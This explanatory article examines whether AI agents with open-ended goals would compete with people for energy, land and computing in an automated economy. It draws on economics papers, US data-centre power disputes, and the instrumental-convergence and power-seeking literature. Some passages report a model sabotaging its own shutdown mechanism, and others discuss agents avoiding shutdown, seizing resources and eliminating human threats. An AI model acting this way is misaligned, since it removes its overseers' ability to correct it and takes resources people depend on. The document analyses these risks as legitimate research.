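# Whether artificial agents with open-ended goals would compete for resources in an automated economy

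## What the question means

An automated economy is one in which machines can do all productive work, including management and research. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the machines in such an economy would seek energy, land, materials and computing power for their own purposes, and whether this would bring them into conflict with people.

An aluminium smelter might have no human staff, only machines that its owners have told to maximise output. The smelter shares a power grid with a nearby town, and because more power always means more metal, the machines spend as much revenue as they can on electricity. When local power plants reach capacity on a cold evening, the price rises until somebody uses less. The town ends up colder or poorer, even though nobody has broken a law and the machines are not trying to harm it.

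### Agents and goals

Computer scientists use the word "agent" in several ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, including a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel settle on a narrower definition: a system capable of complex "goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control". Such a system does not need mental states like a person's. A robot, for example, can cross a room and do complicated work there without having human-like beliefs about the room. In this sense, a machine's goal is whatever its actions reliably work towards, whether or not it has feelings.

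A goal is also different from an instruction. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, point out that current training methods leave an agent's real goals opaque, so someone can know that an agent is optimising without being sure what it is optimising for. They cite a language model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. The smelter's machines might be pursuing output, or something that merely coincided with output while their developers were testing them.

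The most important distinction here is between open-ended goals, which an agent can always advance further with more resources, and satiable goals, which it can fully or almost fully achieve with a limited amount. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives an everyday example of each. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but a person with enough air does not stockpile canisters, so the desire for air is satiable. The desire for wealth is open-ended, because most people who saw an easy way to get a great deal more of it would take it. A small change of wording can turn one kind of goal into the other. For example, an agent that has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website has a satiable goal, but if it has to make as much money as it can, its goal is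 open-ended.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) expresses the condition in symbols, writing π(x) for the payoff an AI gets from x units of resources and X for the total resources available. If π is still rising at X, the AI has a use for everything. If π levels off at some smaller quantity, people keep the rest, though it may be less than they had before. Gans notes that which case applies depends on technology as well as on the AI's goal. A machine that makes paperclips by today's methods can use only certain metals and equipment, so it has no use for other resources. Better methods of turning other materials into paperclips would remove that limit even if the goal stayed the same.

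The definitions become contentious when an agent has several goals at once, as real agents may. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a single unsatiated goal makes the whole set open-ended, and that even a goal as small as painting one car red leaves room for endless spending on checking that the car is red and guarding it against repainting. A LessWrong post, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, calls an agent "resource-hungry" if its returns from extra resources never fall to zero, and argues that an agent can pursue goals well without being resource-hungry. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* takes a middle position, that some of an AI's preferences may take few resources to satisfy even if others are ambitious. The red-car argument does seem to show that almost any agent would have some use for spare resources, but not that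 the use would be worth fighting over, since slightly more certainty about a car's colour may be worth less than the agent would lose by taking resources from others. A satiable goal can also be large enough to leave nothing on Earth for anyone else, as would a goal that took a whole galaxy to satisfy.

### Three meanings of competition

In the plainest sense, competing for resources means outbidding others for them. For example, a smelter wins a power contract, or a site beside a substation, that another bidder also wanted. The seller gains, no law is broken, and the bidder with less to spend loses.

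A dispute at Lake Tahoe shows how hard it can be to tell whether outbidding has occurred. The Nevada utility NV Energy supplies 75% of the power for about 49,000 customers on the Californian side of the lake, but plans to stop in 2027. The Los Angeles Times commentary *A surge in Nevada data center construction threatens the electricity supply* (2026) blames the growth of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. They took 22% of Nevada's generating capacity in 2024, and their share could reach 35% by 2030. NV Energy denies that data centres influenced its decision. Sims's *Nearly 50,000 Lake Tahoe residents have one year to find new power* reports the company's account that it had planned the change since 2009 and delayed it twice. Tahoe is therefore weak evidence that data centres have already outbid other customers. Future competition is easier to foresee, because any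 replacement supply will probably have to travel over NV Energy's lines, where the local utility must compete with much larger buyers.

Agents can also take resources outside the law. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, distinguishes command over resources within a system of property rights from command gained by brute force or by exploiting superior intelligence. His example of the latter is a computer virus, which uses processors and electricity without their owners' consent. Gans models this kind of rivalry as a jungle economy, in which power replaces exchange and a stronger agent can seize everything that weaker ones hold. If the strongest agent has a use for all resources, the only equilibrium is one in which it holds everything. In a market, the same agent would have to stop when its money ran out.

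The remaining sense is crowding out, in which a large buyer raises the price for everyone without targeting a rival. The best-measured case is in upstate New York. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) examines the arrival there of cryptominers, firms that run warehouses of computers to process payments in currencies such as Bitcoin. Power prices rise for many reasons, so the paper uses the price of Bitcoin to isolate the miners' effect. A higher Bitcoin price makes miners want more electricity but gives households no reason to change their use. The paper estimates that mining added $88 a year to the average household's bill and $168 to the average small firm's, or $204 million and $92 million across the region. Extra local tax revenue offset about 14% of the loss. Households mostly paid more rather than using less, since a 10% rise in price reduced their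 use by only about 0.7%.

Where electricity prices cannot rise, crowding out leads to shortages. Chinese provinces set fixed electricity prices, and in the 52 inland cities where Benetton and colleagues found signs of cryptocurrency mining, local investment fell by 19% a year after the miners came and wages fell by 10%. They do not extend these figures to large cities such as Beijing. They also report a Norwegian ammunition maker's complaint that it could not expand because a TikTok data centre had taken the available power. The local utility replied that it served customers in order of arrival and could not add capacity without new infrastructure. In all these cases people wanted the coins and the videos, so this is evidence about how prices and grids behave, not about what machines would pursue for themselves.

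Each kind of competition calls for a different response. Better policing would not help a town that the smelter has lawfully outbid, and giving the town money would do little to stop a virus.

### Ownership and control

Someone owns a machine if they have legal title to it and to what it earns, and controls it if they decide, in practice, what it does and buys. In ordinary companies, ownership and control are already separate, because shareholders own the company and managers make the decisions. The separation is greater in the smelter, where the owners have title to every megawatt-hour but the machines chose the bid, perhaps for reasons none of the owners could follow.

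The law has not settled what should happen in that gap. Hadfield and Koh describe two options. A state could require a registered person or firm to answer for everything an agent does. But few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and the instructions people give to agents are becoming more general. A state could instead treat agents somewhat like corporations, as legal persons that can sue and be sued. An agent would then need assets in its own name and under its own control, so that a court had something to seize, and this could make it an owner in the full sense.

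An artificial agent could use up resources without being conscious or a legal person. Korinek calls the output that people or machines use to maintain, improve or multiply themselves "absorption", and he stresses that absorbing resources takes no consciousness. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business), he writes, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". Absorption doesn't require legal personhood either, since a virus uses resources without it.

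Hadfield and Koh summarise an extreme case, a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some mutant machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and the market cannot reliably tell them apart from sound ones. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, all activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The result is theoretical and depends heavily on the market failing to detect the mutants, but it does not require the machines to have awareness or legal standing.

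It is harder to settle who is absorbing the resources, because measurements such as electricity use would be the same whichever answer is right. The Darden article reports that Korinek regards firms such as Google and Facebook as early artificial agents, and treats the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018 as resources going to the machines. Someone else could say that the servers exist to please users and enrich shareholders, and that the machines absorbed nothing for themselves.

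### What would stay scarce

Rivalry over a resource arises only when it is scarce. If the town's utility could build new plants overnight at a constant cost, the smelter's bids would lead it to supply more electricity without raising the town's price. Korinek therefore locates the danger to humanity in the scarcity of factors that nobody can reproduce, and he names land and energy. Economists call an input whose supply cannot grow, or grows only slowly, a fixed factor. Cheap machine labour would ease many supply limits, since machines could build power stations as well as smelters, but some would ease slowly and others perhaps never.

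Land is the clearest case, especially location, because nobody can make another site beside the same river or substation. Energy is scarce over shorter periods, because new plants and grid connections take time and money. Bringing more Californian power to Lake Tahoe, for instance, would require hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of lines over the Sierra Nevada. For materials, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) contrasts human bodies, made of common elements that nature recycles, with current machines, most of which use non-renewable materials in declining supply. It also notes that designers might find more sustainable substitutes, which would weaken the contrast. Computing hardware counts too, because machine labour runs on it and specialised capacity adjusts slowly.

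Whether these things would also become expensive is a separate matter. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with three goods: one that automation makes cheap, one in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either use directly or turn into the automated good. Buyers divide whatever they do not spend on the automated good between the other two in a constant ratio. It follows that

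total rent on the fixed good = (β/γ) × (M − qX),

where M is the stock of the basic resource, q and X are the price and quantity of the automated good, and β and γ are the weights that buyers put on the fixed good and on direct use of the basic resource. Suppose M is 100, the weights are equal, and people spend 40 on the automated good. The rent is 60. Now let automation halve the price q. If people buy the same quantity as before, they spend 20 and the rent rises to 80. If they buy three times as much, they spend 60 and the rent falls to 40. Cheap production can therefore push land rents either way, depending on how far demand expands.

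Computing power is different again in Song's model, where a fixed stock of chips can lose nearly all its scarcity value if each chip does ever more work while demand for the output stays the same. A hard cap on total throughput preserves that value as long as the cap continues to bind. Song wrote the preprint with extensive AI assistance and discloses that the proofs still need a final manual check, though the rent formula is simple enough to confirm by hand.

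People and machines compete only over scarce things that serve the goals of both. Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that advanced AI would change the kind of scarcity that matters without ending it, and his examples include the personal hospitality that brings customers back to coffee shops. A machine whose goal is to smelt aluminium has no use for that hospitality. It is much more likely to compete with people for electricity.

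### Four views and where they part

One view is that machines will remain property, so everything they buy reflects derived demand, in which an input is wanted only because some person wants what it produces. Another is that an open-ended goal gives a machine its own reasons to gather resources, whoever owns it. A third is that machines are a separate source of demand alongside people, and that this demand may make people richer or poorer depending on how productive the machines are and how scarce the fixed factors are. A more hopeful view is that secure property rights would turn rivalry into trade.

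The property view and the open-ended-goals view disagree about whether the owner's purposes or the machine's own goals determine what the machine buys. Much of the case for the open-ended-goals view rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some of the same means. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* states and then criticises the version about power, which holds that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it.

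People who expect agents to trade have to explain why an agent strong enough to seize resources would keep paying for them. For those who count machines as a separate source of demand, much depends on the empirical question of whether machines would add more to output than they absorb.

Even if every machine obeys the law, there is disagreement about whether people could earn a living by trading with them. A familiar argument holds that people could always gain from trade with more productive machines. In AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, an interview for an American think tank, Korinek accepts that both sides can gain. But he says this does not guarantee terms good enough for people to live on, and wages could fall below that level. The residents of the smelter's town might keep their houses, their legal rights and their access to the power market, and still be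 unable to afford power.

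## The view that machines stay property and serve human demand

If machines remain property, a smelting machine is capital, like a furnace or a lorry. It uses electricity only because somebody wants aluminium, and its owners collect what it earns. On this view, the residents of the smelter's town lost their cheap power to other people, the smelter's owners and customers.

### Derived demand

The smelter's demand for electricity comes from its customers' demand for metal. Suppose a tonne of aluminium sells for $2,800, takes 14 megawatt-hours of electricity to make, and costs another $1,400 in ore, equipment and everything else. The owners can pay up to $100 per megawatt-hour before they lose money. If customers switch to other materials and the price of the metal drops to $2,100, the owners' limit drops to $50. The smelter may outbid the town in either case, but the amount it can bid is limited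 by what its customers will pay for aluminium.

On the property view, the smelter was badly run, because maximising output left its owners with little or nothing. Owners who noticed would tell the machines to maximise profit instead, and the machines would then stop buying power once an extra tonne cost more to make than it sold for. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept that a machine might have an open-ended goal, while arguing that owners would have good reason to correct any goal that cost them money.

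*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, applies the idea of derived demand to software agents that shop, search and negotiate for people. People do not generally enjoy watching an agent compile price lists for gas grills, so they use the agent only because they want a grill. The agent's provider, in turn, buys chips and electricity only because customers want the agent.

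The same chapter explains why the earnings would not stay with the agent. A good human estate agent can charge a percentage of the sale price because good agents are scarce and the reward makes them work harder. Neither reason applies to software, which providers can copy at negligible cost and which gets no utility from money. Fees should therefore tend to fall, although they could rise with the stakes of a deal if better performance takes more computing. What customers pay goes to the firms that supply the agent, the chips and the power.

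The legal status of machines as property is probably the best reason to think that they would make no economic demands of their own. In a market, wanting something has no effect without money to spend on it. A machine that doesn't own its earnings has only the budget its owner allows, so it cannot lawfully bid for power on its own account, whatever goal it has picked up in training. It could still spend the owner's budget on the wrong things, so the property view depends on how well agents follow the people they act for.

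Derived demand can also be very large. Many people have an open-ended desire for wealth, and machines working for them would buy as much as their owners could profitably use.

### Agents and their principals

Economists call the person or firm an agent acts for its principal. Shahidi and colleagues expect principals to use AI agents when they would otherwise decide badly for lack of information or attention, or when an agent can decide about as well, or even a little worse, with far less effort. In both cases the agent has to learn what its principal wants, and either of them can make mistakes. Nobody can rank Netflix's entire catalogue for an agent, and an agent can misread even a clear request. Selling a house is fairly easy to delegate because most sellers care about price and speed. Buying one is harder to delegate because a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the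 local schools.

Some agents may also serve someone other than the person who gives them instructions. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring to every website from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent may know the site better, but it can steer purchases towards whatever suits the platform. This is consistent with the property view, because the purchase still serves some human interest, though perhaps not that of the person paying.

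Hadfield and Koh, in a chapter of the same NBER volume, ask what happens to prices when agents slightly misjudge what their principals want. People end up with the wrong goods, as if they had chosen badly themselves, and prices may also become a less accurate guide to what people want. Suppose agents buy heating for a million households. If some buy too much and others too little, their errors cancel and the price of power stays about right. According to Hadfield and Koh, this requires that each buyer be too small to move the price much, and that the errors average zero and be independent of one another. If every household uses a copy of the same model, and that model overestimates how warm people like to be, the errors add up. The price of power rises, and suppliers build power stations to produce heat that nobody wanted, so people's wishes no longer explain the demand, even though people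 still pay for it.

Hadfield and Koh doubt that agents pursue the goals their developers intend, and they compare a developer to an employer writing a contract. An employer cannot list everything that might happen at work, and a developer cannot specify the right reward for every situation. Employees fill the gaps with shared norms, but nobody can reliably predict how a trained network will fill them. The evidence on current models is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models made choices much like those of textbook consumers, and other work in which researchers dispute whether the models' preferences are stable or can be steered. They also cite a test in which a model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. This matters because the property view assumes that owners can correct their machines.

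The two chapters support the property view less than their vocabulary of principals and agents suggests. Shahidi and colleagues define agents as systems that act for people and explicitly set superintelligent AI aside. Hadfield and Koh consider unfaithful agents but leave open how such agents would behave. Neither chapter shows that purchases would still trace back to a human want in an economy where machines managed other machines.

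### Rivalry between owners

Obedient machines would still compete for resources, because their owners do. Delegation could make that competition harsher. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the client often gets better terms, so clients gain by sending one. Human negotiators come with their own temperaments, but Hadfield and Koh point out that clients could in theory choose an AI agent's preferences freely. If the smelter and the town both sent agents that would rather walk away than concede, they could lose a power contract they both wanted. The owners would then have deliberately given their machines goals that differ from their own.

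Data centres and other customers already compete for electricity in this way, and in 2026 the competition became a political fight in several American states. The largest fight is in Texas, where requests from large users to join the main grid reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) compares this with the grid's record demand of 91 gigawatts, reached that July. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing the approvals that let data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power. The state resumed issuing environmental permits to data centres in November, but according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, no public record showed by 28 November that the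 grid pause had ended.

Developers will not build everything in the queue. In September, ERCOT excluded 302 gigawatts of requests from its first group study and conditionally placed 66 gigawatts in its top tier. Even that tier equals almost three-quarters of the record peak demand.

Phoenix has a smaller version of the same problem. The Salt River Project, a local utility, plans to add 4,700 megawatts by 2035, and about 3,000 of them could go to data centres, according to KJZZ's *SRP board members weighing benefits of data center moratorium* (2026). Board members asked about pausing new agreements. The utility's chief lawyer said a pause was probably not possible, because state law requires the utility to serve any eligible customer in return for its monopoly.

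Households can also lose out before a data centre uses any power. Times Leader's *Pa. consumer advocate files complaint aimed at forcing data centers to pay* reports that the expectation of new data centres has already raised bills in Pennsylvania, because it led to record prices at the auctions where utilities secure their supply.

Regulators have mostly responded by changing who pays. Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026) cites a count of 77 special tariffs for large users, pending or in place, across 36 states. An Ohio tariff requires new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. WUSF's *Regulators reject Duke’s data center rate structure* (2026) reports that Florida's regulators rejected a Duke Energy tariff partly because the company had not shown that data centres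 would cover their full cost.

A 2025 Texas law addresses who gets power in a shortage, which cost rules do not decide. When the grid is so short of power that network companies must cut customers off, the law requires them to curtail non-critical large users that connected after the end of 2025. Under such a rule, the smelter could lose its supply on the cold evening no matter how much it had bid.

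All the parties to these disputes are people or organisations that people run, and none of them has needed to ask what goals the data centres' software might have. This fits the property view, but it is weak evidence for it because human managers still run today's data centres for paying customers.

### Who would own the machines

If the income from machines goes to their owners, what people can buy depends on what they own. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* observes that in every standard economic model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero once automation goes far enough. Machines that can do everything people can, and that outnumber people, generate more income for their owners than people can earn by working.

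In their essay on inequality, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove a long-standing check on wealth. In the past, equipment needed workers to use it, and a worker with two hands had little use for a third hammer. So as the rich accumulated equipment, each new piece earned less and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

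Trammell and Patel estimate the result using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans have around half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The coefficient for publicly traded shares is above 0.9, and 42% of Americans own none. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might reach 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

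Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing after that, because the rich save more and can enter private investments that are closed to small savers. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started richest and reinvested most. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is importing equipment that makes underused workers more productive. Owning land or minerals might not make up for this, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. They think that share could stay low for a long time, though they expect it to approach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

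The blogger thezvi argues in *Dos Capital* that several assumptions behind this forecast are unlikely to hold. One is that the world becomes stable enough for families to pass on their wealth. Another, unstated, is that a world of such machines would continue to support human life. The ownership figures are better supported than the forecast, and they are enough to show that machines that serve their owners would not necessarily serve everyone.

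People could also differ in the agents that act for them. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether people have an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. These advantages compound when a firm with thousands of excellent agents deals with a customer who has one mediocre agent. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently out-negotiated a weaker consumer agent. They also say the gap could narrow, because running a model is getting cheaper and a better agent may add little on many tasks, so most people might have one that is good enough. Such an agent could find the town's residents the cheapest power contract, but residents with no income still could not pay the bill.

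### How competition could favour machines anyway

The main objection to the property view is that competition between firms and between states could direct resources to machines, whatever the machines' goals, even if owners hold title to everything. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside gave an early version in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argued that companies and armies that hand decisions to AI systems would outcompete those that hold back, so each has a reason to give up more control than it would like. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop the argument across the economy, culture and the state.

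The argument for this view begins with the cost advantages of AI systems over human workers. Training a human expert takes years, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing and run it day and night. Employers of people also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI systems currently carry few equivalent costs. Once firms and workers expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in human skills, which makes the machines even more attractive.

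Firms that refuse to delegate then fall behind their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to move beyond routine work to choosing investments and suppliers, and these systems may eventually make such decisions better and faster than people. Strict human oversight could then become too expensive to keep. The smelter's owners might prefer that a person approve each power purchase, but a competitor whose machines bid within milliseconds would get the hours when power is cheapest.

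As machines replace workers, most people's spending matters less. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Firms produce what ordinary people want largely because those people have wages to spend, so if wages shrink, that part of the economy shrinks too.

If wages fall and profits rise by the same amount, the money still belongs to people, although to fewer of them. This leaves a gap in the argument, because resources would end up with machines only if the owners left their profits in the business. Trammell and Patel's point about reinvestment helps explain why the most successful owners might be the ones who do.

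Two firms might each start with 100 machines that produce enough in a year to increase their number by 20%. One firm pays half of its output to its owners and grows by 10% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 20%. After 20 years the first firm has about 670 machines and the second about 3,800. The first firm's owners receive nearly seven times as much as they did at the start, but the share of the two firms' combined output that goes to people has fallen from 25% to about 7.5%, even though no machine has a goal of its own.

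Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs, and resources in fixed supply, such as land, can turn relative disempowerment into absolute. Total output in the example grows more than 22-fold. If the price of land rose in step with output, people with seven times their old income could afford less than a third of the land they once could. Land prices need not rise that much, though, since rents can move either way in Song's model.

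Governments might also become less responsive. They have long depended on their citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues credit this dependence with much of the spread of public education and political rights. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would be in a similar position.

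Each part of this process could strengthen the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits lobbying against limits on it, much as tobacco companies spent theirs to influence policy. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

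The individual incentives are familiar, but the evidence that they would combine in this way is mostly historical analogy. *Gradual Disempowerment* also relies on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. In a fully automated economy, that progress would already have happened, so this doubt is mainly about whether such an economy would arise.

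### Whether people could redirect output

Defenders of the property view can reply that competition does not take away anyone's power to decide. Shareholders can demand dividends or replace managers, and voters can elect governments that limit what machines use. Disputes over data centres in 2026 give this reply some support. New York has paused new data centres (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*). The US House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 to make states consider charging large users their full costs, although Senate Democrats then blocked the bill. In Texas, Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data-centre approvals paused until legislators passed new laws (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). Voters may have had many other reasons for choosing her, but opposition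 to data centres had grown in both parties.

These politicians answer to people who still work, pay taxes and staff the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to depend less on people in these ways. The disputes show that people can redirect resources now, but not whether they could still do so once governments no longer needed them.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that redistribution could become easier in an automated economy, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work. They also suggest that political power may come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that a society could deliberately keep that ability widespread enough for people to demand a say. This seems a precarious basis for democracy, and they mention the worry that a ruling elite with an obedient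 robot army could suppress revolts much more easily.

Redirecting output also becomes harder when investors can go elsewhere. They can do this by putting new machines in another country, without moving existing ones. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor starts with equal amounts of capital in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by sending all new investment to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the second country has twice as much of that capital as the first after around a decade, but at 100% this takes no more than a year. Regulation also has gaps within a single state. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that data centres with their own generators, such as gas turbines, are exempt from the Texas grid pause.

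Shareholders might be in a stronger position. In the two-firm example, the owners of the faster-growing firm could decide in year 20 to stop expanding and pay themselves everything it produced. Most output would then go to people again, although to very few of them. This assumes that the owners would accept falling behind any competitor that kept growing, that they still understood what their 3,800 machines were doing, and that the machines would obey an order to stop growing. The last assumption is less certain if growth has become a goal of the machines' own.

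## The view that open-ended goals give machines a reason to gather resources

Machines might gather resources even if nobody gave them that goal, because extra resources help with many other goals. A machine that smelts aluminium, one that looks for new medicines and one that proves theorems could all use more electricity and computing power. If their goals are open-ended, each would always have some reason to get more, whatever its owners wanted.

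### The argument from Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with almost any goal would converge on a few "basic drives", such as acquiring resources, that increase their influence and freedom of action. This summary of his claim comes from *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea the instrumental convergence thesis and gave its best-known statement in 2012.

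Bostrom assumes that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* illustrates this with agents that want only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Bostrom also assumes that an intelligent agent is good at finding ways to achieve its goals. He then claims that a few things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations: survival, keeping its present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips can't make any if it no longer exists, and will probably make fewer if it stops wanting them. Bostrom concludes that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.

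This becomes alarming when people hold resources the agent could use. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, including people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) includes a similar example from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research. Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture.

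Tarsney (2025) says in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the argument needs two further premises before it predicts catastrophe. These are that developers would find it hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that training had removed its tendency to seek power, and that an agent with superhuman abilities and a desire for power would be extremely dangerous. Tarsney defends neither premise. Gallow mentions two objections to earlier steps in the argument but sets them aside. Machines might do all sorts of work without wanting anything, and an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something random.

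Some goals give an agent no reason to gather resources. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its technology or hoard supplies, the milk would arrive later.

### Formal versions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, states the argument mathematically. In Thorstad's outline, their model divides the universe into regions and time into steps. At each step, a single agent decides how to distribute its resources across the regions and what to do in each, and the resources it spends may yield new ones. The agent values the state of each region separately and maximises the total. In this model, the agent has no objection to draining a region whose state it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to drain any region whose resources would do more for its goals elsewhere.

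For example, the smelter and the town might be two regions with ten units of electricity each. If the agent gains one point for every unit it uses at the smelter and nothing for anything that happens in the town, it takes all ten of the town's units. It still takes all ten if it gains half a point for each unit the town keeps. It leaves the town's supply alone only if it gains more than one point for each unit the town keeps. An agent's slight concern for other people may therefore not protect them.

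The example also shows why Thorstad thinks the model gives little support to instrumental convergence. The town's fate depends on how the agent weighs the town's needs against its own output. Advanced agents would be dangerous if they weighed these as badly as the agent in the example, but someone would have to show that they would. The model also has only one decision-maker, so it can represent resistance from the town, or a price for the town's power, only as a cost of draining the region.

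Turner and colleagues took a more general approach, using the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures the agent's patience, with future rewards counting for more as γ rises. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

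power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't affect. The fraction at the front puts the total on a per-step scale, and the average runs over many possible sets of rewards. Suppose each state's reward is a random draw, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it chooses has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

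The main results come from counting the outcomes each choice leaves open. Suppose one choice lets an agent reach any of three outcomes, and another lets it reach only a fourth. If the values of the four outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the choice that keeps three open is the right one three times in four. Turner and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to four outcomes, and 18 of them put the highest value among the three. They prove that when the options after one choice include a relabelled copy of the options after another, under certain conditions the choice with more options is best for at least half of the ways to reassign values among the outcomes, leaving ties aside.

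They apply this to shutdown, which these models usually represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. For most sets of rewards, a very patient agent does better by avoiding that state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards would favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

None of these theorems is about resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the requirement of optimality and finds similar tendencies in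 many decision-makers whose behaviour can be redirected towards different targets, including some that learn from experience.

### Useful, worth pursuing and worth taking

Bostrom argues that many agents would pursue resources because resources would be useful to them. Gallow rejects this inference. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take and he would probably fail.

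A cost can change the result of the counting example. Suppose the four values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and keeping three outcomes open costs the agent an amount c on the same scale. Comparing the best of three draws, minus c, with the remaining draw gives

chance that keeping three open is best = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

The share of agents that should choose the extra options is 75% if the choice is free, 65% if it costs 0.1, 50% if it costs 0.25, and 27% if it costs 0.5. The extra options are equally useful in every case, but at a cost of 0.5 most agents should do without them.

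People sometimes reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. This is right for costs such as boredom or distaste, but it seems less convincing for time and materials, because an agent that can build a power station with half the steel has more steel left for almost any purpose.

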